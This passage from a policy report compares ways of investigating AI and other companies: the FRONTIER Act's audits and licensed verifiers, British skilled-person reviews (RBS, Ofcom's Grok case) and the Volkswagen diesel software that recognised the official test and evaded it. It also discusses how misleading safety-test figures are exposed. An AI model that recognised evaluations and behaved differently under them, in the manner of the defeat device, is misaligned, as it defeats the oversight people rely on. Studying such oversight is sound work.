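Neither board could fine a company. The main model for separating investigation from punishment is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. It can issue subpoenas and enter accident sites but cannot punish airlines or manufacturers. A body can therefore have strong investigative powers without the power to punish.

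The first reason for the separation is candour. An engineer who warned her managers about a filter is more likely to explain what happened if the person asking cannot fine her employer. The second reason is technical cooperation. The NTSB lets aircraft manufacturers help its investigators because they know the machines best, which would be harder if the NTSB also prosecuted them. The third reason is that a regulator may have contributed to the accident. Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s partly so that it could criticise the department.

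Even if the board cannot impose penalties itself, the FTC or an injured customer could use the engineer's statement in a case against the company unless the law prevents it. Federal law keeps the NTSB's accident reports, including their conclusions on probable cause, out of lawsuits for damages, but courts can still admit its investigators' factual findings.

Accounts of the ROOT CAUSE Act differ on liability. Infosecurity Magazine says that reviews "would not assign civil or criminal liability". ExecutiveGov says that nobody would face liability based on the findings, which sounds like immunity. Infosecurity Magazine's version would leave other authorities free to use whatever the board published, and it is more likely to be right because Congress would rarely grant such broad immunity in passing.

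A board that cannot punish also cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. Publication creates pressure, but a developer might accept bad publicity to avoid an expensive repair. Another body therefore needs the power to order the repair. The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed proposal for such a body.

### The FRONTIER Act's audits

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the bill on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and two kinds of outside examination.

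An annual compliance audit would apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. It resembles the Illinois audit, and the developer chooses the auditor. But the auditor is allowed access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as records, so it has a much stronger case for interviewing the engineer and testing the filter.

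The bill also closes the gap over redactions that Illinois left open, though its drafting is untidy. One clause gives the Under Secretary access to the redacted audit report. Another requires a developer that redacts any such publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. If both clauses stay in the bill, the second should prevail in practice, because the Under Secretary will already have the full text.

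In another respect the federal audit is narrower, because it covers only compliance with the developer's own framework, whereas the Illinois audit also covers misleading statements. The bill does ban false statements in the reports that accompany new models, but only if the developer makes them knowingly. A knowing false statement is harder to prove than deception under the FTC Act.

The second examination applies to "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. They must hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The organisation would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, not just whether staff followed the framework. A developer that promised only to "review" its filter could pass the compliance audit but fail this examination.

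The standard of adequacy is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. No test of a filter can establish whether they do, and two competent organisations might reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk does fit the 99% claim better than the Illinois definition, because it includes help with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon" that isn't publicly available. Both definitions use the same threshold for the scale of harm.

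Verifiers would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have no chance to soften the findings before officials saw them. If a developer received a report on 1 June recommending that it retrain the filter, it would have until 15 June to tell the verifier what it would do. The verifier would then have up to seven days from receiving that answer to judge whether it was adequate, and the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a follow-up report by 1 July.

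The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, check repairs or examine changes in risk after an incident. This is the closest the bill comes to a commissioned investigation. The Under Secretary would have to decide that the assessment is necessary for one of those purposes, but wouldn't need to suspect the developer of anything. The bill seems to let the Under Secretary direct a licensed verifier other than the one the developer hired, which would help when the first verifier's reliability is in doubt.

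Officials could read the full assessment and its supporting materials on request. They would have no general subpoena power and no right to enter premises, so they would rely mostly on the verifier for information about the company. A developer might object that a licensed verifier with compulsory access is acting for the government, and that *Barlow's* therefore requires a warrant. Courts have sometimes treated private parties as agents of the government when the law directs their searches. The bill has no warrant procedure, and refusing access could cost $1 million a day, which makes a constitutional challenge plausible.

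Verifiers have a stronger reason to be thorough than the auditors in Illinois do. They can lose their licences if a model they verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient repair. But the bill protects them from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except claims for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so the threat of losing their licences would have to be their main incentive.

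The bill penalises a developer that fails to answer a recommendation but contains no specific penalty for rejecting one, though the Under Secretary must make rules on when corrective action is mandatory. If there is an imminent catastrophic risk, a verifier must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model. The Secretary can issue a first order, lasting up to 45 days, before preparing a technical assessment, so an urgent case would not have to wait for a full investigation. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable. Violating either order can cost $10 million a day.

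### The effect on state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the clause targets laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. Illinois's compulsory audit would therefore end, although a state could argue that duties already in force are not "new". California's register of auditors might survive because it regulates auditors, not developers.

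State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports under the federal law and sue to enforce it. The bill also preserves general consumer protection law, so states could still investigate a deceptive advertisement for a filter. However, they could no longer demand a stricter audit than Congress had chosen.

An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced state rules for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because it displaced so much state law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. The case for a single rule is that a developer would not have to arrange several audits from a small pool of specialists. But if the federal audit proved weak, no state could try a better one.

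Trahan has since moved towards the critics' position. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on 19 November she outlined a version that would displace weaker state laws but keep those that are more protective. She had not published a text by 26 November.

### The bills in December 2026

| Bill | Relevant provision | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
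| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Audits and licensed verifiers | Introduced in the House on 23 July and referred to two committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Incident reports, forensic records and shutdown orders | Introduced on 23 July; in the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act | Independent board with subpoenas | Introduced in the Senate in September; no vote reported |
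| ROOT CAUSE Act | Investigation board inside CISA | Introduced in the House on 18 November; no vote reported |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460) | Protection for employees who report problems | In a House committee since May 2025; not yet considered for amendment |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's committees as the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

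Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve forensic records of incidents. Neither board can make up for missing records after an incident. But according to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve a system offered to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and mainly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it or keep the evidence.

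The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, wants a vote on it before then. He joins the House leadership in January, when Democrats take control of the chamber. He is also drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure that would leave states free to go further.

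## Skilled-person reviews in Britain, from banks to algorithms

The FRONTIER Act would let an American official send a licensed verifier into an AI company. British regulators have been able to order something similar at banks since 2001. Section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets them require a report on a firm from a "skilled person", an independent expert whom the regulator appoints or approves and the firm usually pays. Parliament has since copied the power into laws on online safety, digital competition and data protection, so it now covers some AI products.

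Two regulators share the original power. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

### How a section 166 review works

A review can cover any matter on which the regulator has demanded, or could demand, information from the firm. The Act doesn't require the regulator to suspect a breach. The FCA says it uses reviews when it is concerned about a firm's activities or needs further analysis. It can order a review of a firm it has authorised, another company in the same group, or a business that used to be either.

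The regulator then either appoints the expert itself or orders the firm to do so. If the firm makes the appointment, the regulator must nominate the expert or approve the firm's choice. Either way, the expert must appear to the regulator to have the necessary skills. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* originally provided only for a report that the firm supplied. Regulators have been able to appoint the expert themselves since April 2013.

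The FCA sets the scope of every review, and the firm bears the cost. The firm pays the expert directly if it does the hiring, but when the FCA hires the expert, it can recover its expenses from the firm as a fee.

The firm must give the expert all the help the expert reasonably requires. Anyone who provides the firm with services related to the matter, or used to, must do the same. If they refuse, the regulator can ask a court for an injunction. If a bank used another company's AI model to detect fraud, an expert reviewing the bank's controls could ask the model's developer for its test results, and the developer would have to help even though no financial regulator supervises it.

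The report goes to the regulator in the form it has specified. FCA rules require a firm's contract with the expert to let the expert raise serious concerns directly with the regulator, so the firm can't hide them until the report is ready. The regulator may use the findings to agree remedies with the firm. The FCA warns that even a report commissioned only for diagnosis could lead it to appoint an investigator or take enforcement action. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

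### Between a demand for documents and an investigator

Section 166 comes between a power to demand documents and two powers to appoint investigators.

| Section | Power | What the regulator needs | Who finds the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | Demand information and documents | A reasonable need connected with its functions | The firm |
| 166 | Require a skilled person's report | A matter on which it could demand information | An independent expert |
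| 167 | Investigate a firm generally | Good reason | Investigators who can compel the firm's staff to answer questions |
| 168 | Investigate a particular breach or offence | Circumstances suggesting one | Investigators who can also question outsiders |

The regulator doesn't have to use these powers in order. The FCA's *Reports by skilled persons (section 166)*, part of an enforcement guide, distinguishes them by purpose. The FCA prefers investigators when it mainly wants historic evidence to decide whether to take enforcement action. A skilled person is more suitable when it wants expert analysis or advice on how to fix problems.

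The 99% claim could raise both kinds of question. A skilled person could calculate the filter's true block rate, explain why the company's test overstated it and recommend a better test. Investigators who can compel answers would be better placed to establish which manager decided to drop 400 requests and whether that manager meant to mislead anyone.

A related power, section 166A, lets the regulator have a skilled person collect or update information, at the firm's expense, when the firm has failed to provide it or keep it up to date. If a developer claimed its old test files were too disorganised to hand over, an AI regulator with this power could send someone to organise them.

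### How many reviews, and at what price

The FCA ordered 31 reviews in the 2025/26 financial year. It appointed the expert itself in five and let the firm do so in the other 26. Twelve reviews concerned financial crime, eight concerned controls and risk management, and only one was mainly about technology and information management. The figures exclude reviews ordered by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which reports its own.

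The 19 reviews that finished during the year cost £47.6 million in total, an average of about £2.5 million. Costs varied widely. According to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026), a review of one insurance intermediary cost £257,940, and reviews of two insurers cost £366,844 together. The other 16 reviews cost about £2.9 million each on average.

The average British review costs several times as much as Brundage and colleagues expect for an AAL-1 audit of an AI system, probably because the review's experts often have to work through years of customer files. Thirty-one reviews is a small number for a regulator that oversees tens of thousands of firms. Even in finance, where the power is long established, officials treat a commissioned investigation as exceptional.

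### The review of RBS

The best-known review examined how Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) treated small businesses in financial trouble. RBS moved these customers into its Global Restructuring Group (GRG), which was supposed to help them recover. In November 2013 Lawrence Tomlinson, a businessman advising the government, published a report alleging that GRG had pushed viable companies into distress so the bank could profit from fees and cheap property.

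In January 2014 the FCA used section 166 to commission a review from Promontory, a consulting firm, with help from the accounting firm Mazars. The review covered GRG's treatment of smaller business customers from 2008 to 2013 and examined 207 cases in detail. The firms delivered the final report in September 2016, 32 months after the FCA commissioned it.

The experts found no evidence for the most serious allegation, that RBS had set out to engineer customers' transfer to GRG. The customers it transferred had shown clear signs of financial difficulty. But the experts found that GRG had treated customers badly on a large scale. It concentrated on raising prices and reducing debt without enough thought for whether a business could survive. It often failed to explain its charges, handled complaints poorly and did not properly manage the conflict of interest created by West Register, an RBS company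 that bought property from distressed customers.

About nine in ten of the potentially viable businesses in the sample had suffered some inappropriate treatment, and in roughly one in six this had probably caused material financial distress. Demanding documents would not have been enough to produce those figures, because someone had to judge in each case whether the business was viable and what a competent bank would have done. An AI investigation would often require similar judgement. For example, a log can show that a filter let a request through, but an expert has to decide whether the answer would have helped an attacker.

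In November 2016 the FCA published a summary of the review, a few pages long. On the same day, RBS announced that it would refund some fees and set up a complaints process overseen by a retired judge, and it set aside £400 million for both. The review therefore produced some redress without a penalty, long before any regulator had completed a case against the bank.

The full report initially remained secret. Section 348 of the Act makes it a crime for the FCA to disclose confidential information unless the people who supplied it and those it concerns consent, or an exception applies. Businesses that had dealt with GRG wanted to read the findings about their treatment, and the BBC obtained a leaked copy in August 2017. The FCA published a much longer summary that autumn, but the House of Commons Treasury Committee was not satisfied and ordered it to hand over the full report. The committee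 published the report in February 2018 under parliamentary privilege, which protects Parliament's publications from legal action. The public therefore received the full findings 17 months after the regulator did, and only because the committee had stronger powers than the regulator.

The FCA had meanwhile opened its own investigation. In July 2018 it announced that it could not discipline RBS for the conduct the review had found, because most lending to businesses fell outside the activities it regulated. It also considered banning senior managers for not being fit and proper, but concluded after taking legal advice that such a case had no reasonable prospect of success. The stricter regime for senior managers in banks began only in 2016, after the conduct had taken place.

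Four and a half years after it commissioned the review, the FCA knew in detail what RBS had done but had no sanction to apply. Still, the review disproved one allegation, confirmed others and encouraged RBS to pay compensation. Section 166 lets the regulator examine conduct that it has no power to punish, so a legislature that copied the section for AI would need to decide separately which false or careless safety claims break the law, and whether the expert's report may be published.

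### Online safety: the full set of steps

The *Online Safety Act 2023* gives Ofcom, the British communications regulator, nearly every step of a graduated system. The Act covers search services, services that publish pornography and services where users share content with one another. Their main duties are to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and of content that harms children.

Under section 100, Ofcom can demand any information it needs for its online safety work from a provider or almost anyone else who appears to have it. It can also require the recipient to generate new information. Recipients commit an offence if they knowingly or recklessly give false information, or destroy a document to keep it from Ofcom. Ofcom can also require a company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer, who may be personally liable if the company fails to comply.

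Meta, TikTok and X challenged such notices in court. In February 2026, Ofcom had asked them for detailed content moderation figures, including how many posts they had removed and how many users had seen harmful content. X said its notice was the most burdensome it had received from any regulator and that compliance would cost millions of pounds, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*.

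The High Court dismissed the challenges on 30 October. The Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains that Ofcom decides what information it requires, and a court will ask only whether that decision was rational. The court judges for itself whether a notice is proportionate, but it expects evidence. The companies had given large cost estimates without separating the extra cost of the notice from the cost of their existing duties. The court left open whether a series of reasonable notices might together become excessive. The ruling took eight months, but later recipients will find similar arguments harder to make.

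### Tests that a firm must run

Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) derives the power to order a test from two clauses of the Act, which does not state that power outright. One clause allows a notice to require a company to generate information, and the other refers to information from "a test or demonstration of a kind required by a notice". Section 100(3) also lets Ofcom watch remotely, in real time, while the company runs its systems or performs the test. Ofcom must give at least seven days' notice before a remote viewing.

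Suppose a company says the filter on its social network's image generator blocks 99% of requests for sexual images of real people. Ofcom could write its own test requests and send them in a password-protected file, so that staff could not adjust the filter to them in advance. Employees would run the test while an official watched by video call. Ofcom normally discusses a test's design with the company first, but it can keep the requests secret. It can also order a second test to check whether a fix worked.

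This is weaker than the access the EU's AI Office can demand to a general-purpose model. Ofcom cannot operate or change the service, so its officials depend on the company's employees to run the test honestly. Ofcom also expects to use a company's separate test environment where one exists, and to test the live service only in exceptional cases. This avoids disrupting users, but a filter may have different settings in the test environment and the live service, so Ofcom would have to compare them before relying on the result.

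Ofcom expects to ask for most results as totals or averages, which protects personal data but can hide a serious fault. If 50 of 3,000 requests were in Polish and the filter missed ten of those and nothing else, the overall block rate would be 99.7%. The company's claim would appear true even though one in five Polish requests got past the filter. In a good notice, Ofcom would therefore ask for results by language, and preferably for every answer.

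Remote viewing has a large advantage over inspection because it works for companies with no premises in Britain. Many AI developers are in that position, which is less common among banks.

### Experts, interviews and entry

Section 104 extends skilled-person reviews to online services. Ofcom may use one to identify or assess a possible breach, or to understand the risk of one. For the second purpose, it must consider that the provider may be at risk of breaking its duties. This threshold is higher than section 166's but well below reasonable suspicion. The provider pays the expert directly, whoever makes the appointment.

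The duty to help the expert is wider than in finance, covering the provider's current and former workers and other internet companies. For example, an engineer who had moved to a competitor would have to give the expert any help reasonably required to prepare the report.

The *Online Safety Act 2023* makes a skilled person's report compulsory in one situation. Section 121 lets Ofcom require a service to use particular technology to detect terrorist content or child sexual abuse material, but under section 122 Ofcom must first obtain a report from a skilled person it has appointed itself. Getting the report first makes sense because such technology may intrude on users' privacy and few officials could judge its accuracy unaided.

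Once Ofcom opens an investigation, it can use section 106 to require the provider's managers and employees to attend interviews and answer questions. It can also summon people who held those jobs at the relevant time, even if they live abroad, although making a foreign resident comply may be difficult.

Section 107 and Schedule 12 let officials enter premises, normally without a warrant if they give seven days' written notice and arrive at a reasonable hour. They can inspect equipment, copy documents and ask people on the premises to explain them. In certain circumstances they can apply for a warrant, but they cannot use either power to enter an office in California.

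Ofcom's guidance largely follows Ayres and Braithwaite's preference for mild measures. When it has a choice, Ofcom will usually pick the least burdensome power that still achieves its purpose. It reserves skilled-person reviews, remote viewing and entry for more serious or complex cases. Unlike the EU rule on source code, this is a policy, and Ofcom can depart from it if it explains why, so a company that was hiding something could not force Ofcom to exhaust one step before taking the next.

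### Competition and data protection

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gives the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) similar powers over the largest technology companies, which it must first designate as having "strategic market status". Section 69 expressly allows the CMA to require a company to perform a specified test or demonstration, and to vary its usual conduct for that purpose. The CMA could, for example, order a search company to show two groups of users different rankings and compare what they clicked. Section 79 provides for skilled persons' reports.

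The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave a comparable power to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. It amended section 146 of the Data Protection Act 2018 so that the ICO can require an organisation to commission a report from an "approved person". The organisation can nominate someone, but the ICO decides whether to approve them and can choose someone else. The 2025 Act also lets the ICO summon people for interviews when it suspects a breach.

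| | Ofcom | CMA | ICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Illegal and harmful online content | Power of the largest digital firms | Use of personal data |
| Ordering a test | Yes, by interpretation of section 100 | Yes, expressly | No express power |
| Expert's report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who pays the expert | Provider | Firm under examination | Organisation under examination |
| Announced use on an AI product by early December 2026 | Information notices to X about Grok | No directed test or expert's report found | No approved person's report found |

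The CMA could already use its powers on some AI. When it designated Google in general search in October 2025, it included the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, so it could order a test of how those summaries select their sources. The regime would not cover whether a model could help somebody attack a computer network, because that has nothing to do with market power.

### The investigation of X over Grok

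The most prominent use of these powers on an AI product has been Ofcom's investigation of X, Elon Musk's social network. In early January 2026, reports spread that people were using Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to create sexual images of real people, including children, and share them on X. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). The following week it began sending X binding demands for information.

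The question was whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal images and done enough to prevent and remove them. X said it had introduced measures to address the problem. A directed test would be the obvious way to check this claim about its safeguards, but the law would limit what testers could request. On 6 February it became a crime to create, or ask for, an intimate image of an adult without consent, so testers would need photographs of people who had agreed. They couldn't lawfully ask for sexual images of children without special authority.

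By October the investigation had produced one concrete result. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that, under specific conditions, users who had not proved they were adults could still see some of the pornography behind X's age checks. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it, but the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case.

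On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content, dropping the child protection duties for the time being without deciding whether X had broken them. It issued a separate warning the same day about how effectively X removes hate and terrorist material (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026).

As of 2 December the Grok case was still open, and Ofcom had not announced a fine or a provisional finding of a breach. It does not appear to have announced a skilled person's report, a test or an inspection either, although it may have used some of these powers without saying so. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

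Almost eleven months is a long time in the life of an AI product. But the investigation found a fault in a safeguard and got it repaired before a final decision, so it has achieved more than the lack of a fine suggests. It has not yet established publicly whether X's measures against sexual images work.

Ofcom could not open the same case against xAI. The Act covers images that users share with one another on X, but generally not images that the separate Grok service creates for a single user. In February Ofcom was still demanding answers from xAI and considering whether to investigate its age checks for pornography. The ICO announced formal investigations of both companies on 3 February, because data protection law covers the use of people's photographs regardless of how the product delivers the result (ICO, 2026). The ICO does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December.

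### Claims about catastrophic risk

None of these laws makes a regulator responsible for checking a developer's claims about catastrophic risk, for example that its model cannot give useful help with a biological weapon or that its agents cannot escape a test environment. According to Ofcom's February statement, a chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Many chatbots do search the web, but the Act still does not cover everything they write.

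The 99% claim about requests for help breaking into networks would therefore fall outside the strongest British powers. The CMA might treat a false figure in an advertisement as a misleading commercial practice, much as the FTC could in the United States. The ICO could ask about any personal data in the filter's training files. If a bank used the chatbot, the FCA could send a skilled person to examine whether the bank relied too heavily on the filter. Each of these inquiries might uncover the 400 dropped requests, but only in the course of examining consumer protection, privacy or banking. The UK AI Security Institute has the expertise to investigate the claim directly but cannot compel anyone to answer its questions.

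### Objections to skilled persons

Financial firms complain most about the cost. At the FCA's average of £2.5 million, a review would take 0.5% of a company's annual revenue if it earned £500 million, and a quarter if it earned £10 million. The firm pays even if the expert finds nothing wrong, so a review can act as a penalty that no court has approved. Regulators reply that they consider proportionality first. They can probably limit the scope for smaller firms, since insurance reviews are much cheaper. For the leading AI developers, the fee would be minor compared with the cost of training one model.

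A second complaint is that regulators hire consultants to make judgments they should make themselves. Hamblin (2016), in *How to survive a section 166 review*, describes compliance officers' dread of the inexperienced official who realises he is out of his depth and calls in KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms. The complaint has some merit, but the alternative may be that the same official proceeds without expert help. A regulator still needs enough knowledge to write the expert's instructions and challenge a weak draft. Ofcom plans to ask for drafts and may ask for regular progress reports, but these help only if someone on its staff can judge them.

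The pool of experts is small. In 2025/26, 11 firms carried out the FCA's 31 reviews. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* describes a panel, divided by subject, from which firms and regulators can select an expert. A panel saves time because the regulator has already checked its members' qualifications, but it also tends to concentrate the work in the same large consultancies.

Those consultancies also sell services to the industry they examine. In *Skilled Persons (s166) Reviews*, Forvis Mazars offers both to act as a firm's skilled person and to help firms through reviews by other consultancies. It calls the process potentially "intrusive, stressful and expensive". The same company could write a critical report on one bank and later help another bank respond to such a report. A consultancy that wants to sell this help has a reason to avoid becoming known for harsh reports, even if there is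 no conflict of interest within either review.

The main safeguard is the regulator's control over the appointment. Ofcom says it will approve a company's candidate only if it finds no conflict of interest that might affect the expert's objectivity. The regulator also sets the questions and receives the report, so a firm cannot seek out a lenient auditor as freely as a developer in Illinois could. Direct appointment offers more protection because the expert's contract is with the regulator, but the FCA appointed the expert directly in only five of its 31 reviews.

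An AI regulator would have reason to appoint the reviewer itself more often, because many of the few qualified evaluators depend on developers for access, contracts or future jobs. Approving the developer's candidate would do little to reduce that dependence. If the regulator hired the evaluator and billed the developer, the evaluator would at least not owe this particular job to the company under review.

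## Volkswagen diesel emissions: a product that recognised the official test

British regulators choose or approve the experts who examine a firm, but the Volkswagen investigation began with researchers whom no regulator had appointed. They didn't need the company's permission, because anyone could get hold of its cars. Since 2008 Volkswagen had sold diesel cars in the United States that passed laboratory tests for nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and lung disease. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

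### Compliance on paper and in the laboratory

A company needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new car in the United States. California's air regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), issues its own certificates. To get a certificate, the company must submit results from a published test, in which the car runs on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. It must also describe and justify any device that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. An unjustified device that weakens the controls in normal driving is a "defeat device", and the EPA won't certify a car that has one.

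Regulators checked the manufacturers' figures. ICCT (2015), a report by the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, says that American confirmatory tests covered about 15% of vehicles and that manufacturers ran about 2,000 tests on cars already in use. The EPA also tested a few dozen used cars a year in its own laboratory. These tests did not expose Volkswagen, because its software recognised the published speed pattern and turned the emissions controls fully on.

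Volkswagen accepted an account of the fraud in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* of January 2017. Its engineers began designing the software in 2006, after managers realised that they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet the new American limit and sell well. When some engineers objected that autumn, a senior manager told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. The company's applications described its emission controls in detail but omitted the software, so an official reading them would have found nothing wrong.

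In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode, and added a check for whether the steering wheel was turning, since it stays still when a car is tested on rollers.

### Three cars on the road

West Virginia University was first approached about a road study on 15 November 2012, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. Thiruvengadam, another member of the team, said in a 2019 presentation that serendipity "played a major role".

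Thompson, Carder and colleagues published *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* on 15 May 2014. The team drove three cars over five routes in California with portable measuring equipment on board, and CARB's laboratory ran the standard test on two of them. The cars, labelled A, B and C in the report, were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The limit was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

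| Car | Standard laboratory test | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| A (Jetta) | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Passat) | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C (BMW X5) | Not tested at CARB's laboratory | At or below the limit, except about 10 times in the hills |

The Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Ordinary causes could not easily explain a gap of that size. Cold engines usually emit more NOx, but the road tests started with warm ones. The Jetta also emitted more while burning soot out of its particle filter, but only by 19% to 90%. The comparison car, a diesel BMW, stayed within the limit on most of the same routes.

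A less thorough road test might have cleared the Passat. Its emissions averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but they stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating and confined their conclusions to the three cars.

### A year of explanations

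Some Volkswagen employees had learned of the results by March 2014. By late April an internal task force was briefing a senior manager on what the company could owe if regulators discovered the software. The maximum civil penalty was $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the roughly 482,000 cars in the first case. Managers decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate.

CARB, working with the EPA, asked increasingly specific questions. On 1 October 2014 Volkswagen staff blamed the discrepancy on driving patterns and technical problems, among other things. Each explanation was plausible enough that the regulators had to check it, and when one failed the company could offer another. High emissions on the road did not by themselves prove a violation, because the legal limit applied to the official test. To prove that the cars had a defeat device, the regulators needed to know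 why emissions rose on the road, which was hard to establish because the people who knew were lying to them.

In December 2014 Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall to update the cars' software. The regulators let it proceed, but CARB said it would check the results itself. According to the plea agreement, an update from around 2014 that Volkswagen presented as an improvement also contained the steering-wheel check, which made the cars better at recognising a test. The agreement does not say whether this was the recall software, though the timing fits. A regulator that checked the update using only the standard test would have seen the cars pass.

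### A changed test and a withheld certificate

CARB began retesting on 6 May 2015. According to its letter to Volkswagen of 18 September that year, a repaired 2012 car emitted somewhat less NOx on the road than before, but still far too much. CARB then changed the laboratory test, running the second phase of the official sequence repeatedly instead of the whole sequence once. The NOx level kept rising, although the exhaust system was hot enough to work properly.

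The altered test removed most of Volkswagen's excuses, because hills, traffic and driving style could explain a bad result on a mountain road but not on rollers in CARB's own laboratory. The test also kept conditions close to those in which the car had passed, so the change in the pattern was the most likely cause of the change in emissions. CARB gave Volkswagen the results on 8 July.

The regulators were also threatening to refuse certificates for the 2016 models. Volkswagen had been able to go on selling cars while the regulators looked for the fault, but now it had to explain the emissions before it could sell the new models, and every week of delay cost it money.

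Despite the threat, managers approved a script on 18 August that would continue the concealment at a meeting with CARB the next day, in the hope of getting the 2016 cars approved. At the meeting an employee disobeyed his instructions and revealed that some cars treated their exhaust differently on rollers and on the road. A manager formally admitted on 3 September that the cars had a defeat device. The EPA and CARB made the case public on 18 September, in CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

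| Step | Dates | Approximate time | What moved the case forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road study | November 2012 to May 2014 | 18 months | A measurement by outsiders |
| Questions, explanations and recall | May to December 2014 | 7 months | CARB's decision to check the repair |
| Wait before the retest | December 2014 to May 2015 | 5 months | New measurements by CARB |
| Retest and altered laboratory test | May to July 2015 | 2 months | A result that the excuses did not fit |
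| Dispute over the 2016 certificates | July to September 2015 | 2 months | The threat of refusal, and an employee who told the truth |

The explanations and the recall took up almost 12 of the 16 months between the university's report and the admission. CARB could have changed its laboratory test in the summer of 2014, because that required no cooperation from Volkswagen.

Volkswagen's German headquarters ordered staff to preserve documents on 1 September 2015, but an in-house lawyer had already told engineers that the order was coming and that they should check their files. Several understood this as advice to delete them, and did. Investigators later recovered much of the material. The company pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice and two other crimes, and paid $2.8 billion in criminal penalties. A preservation order in May 2014 would have come before these deletions, but it would also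 have warned the managers that regulators suspected more than a technical fault.

### The approval that CARB gave too easily

A regulator can waste its power to refuse approval, as CARB did with the larger 3.0-litre engines developed by Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi. On 27 January 2015 CARB told Volkswagen that it would not approve the 2016 cars with these engines until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi staff gave a false assurance on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. CARB had made approval depend on the company's statement when it could have required the cars to pass a test of its own.

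On 25 September 2015, a week after the first case became public, CARB warned all manufacturers that it would begin testing for defeat devices. On 2 November, CARB (2015) told Volkswagen that this testing had found evidence of a defeat device in the larger engines, and the EPA issued a second notice of violation the same day. According to Auto Remarketing's *VW denies claims from EPA’s 2nd diesel violation notice*, the EPA found that the cars changed settings exactly one second after the initial phases of the standard test ended, and then emitted up to nine times the limit. In tests that began differently, emissions were high from the start.

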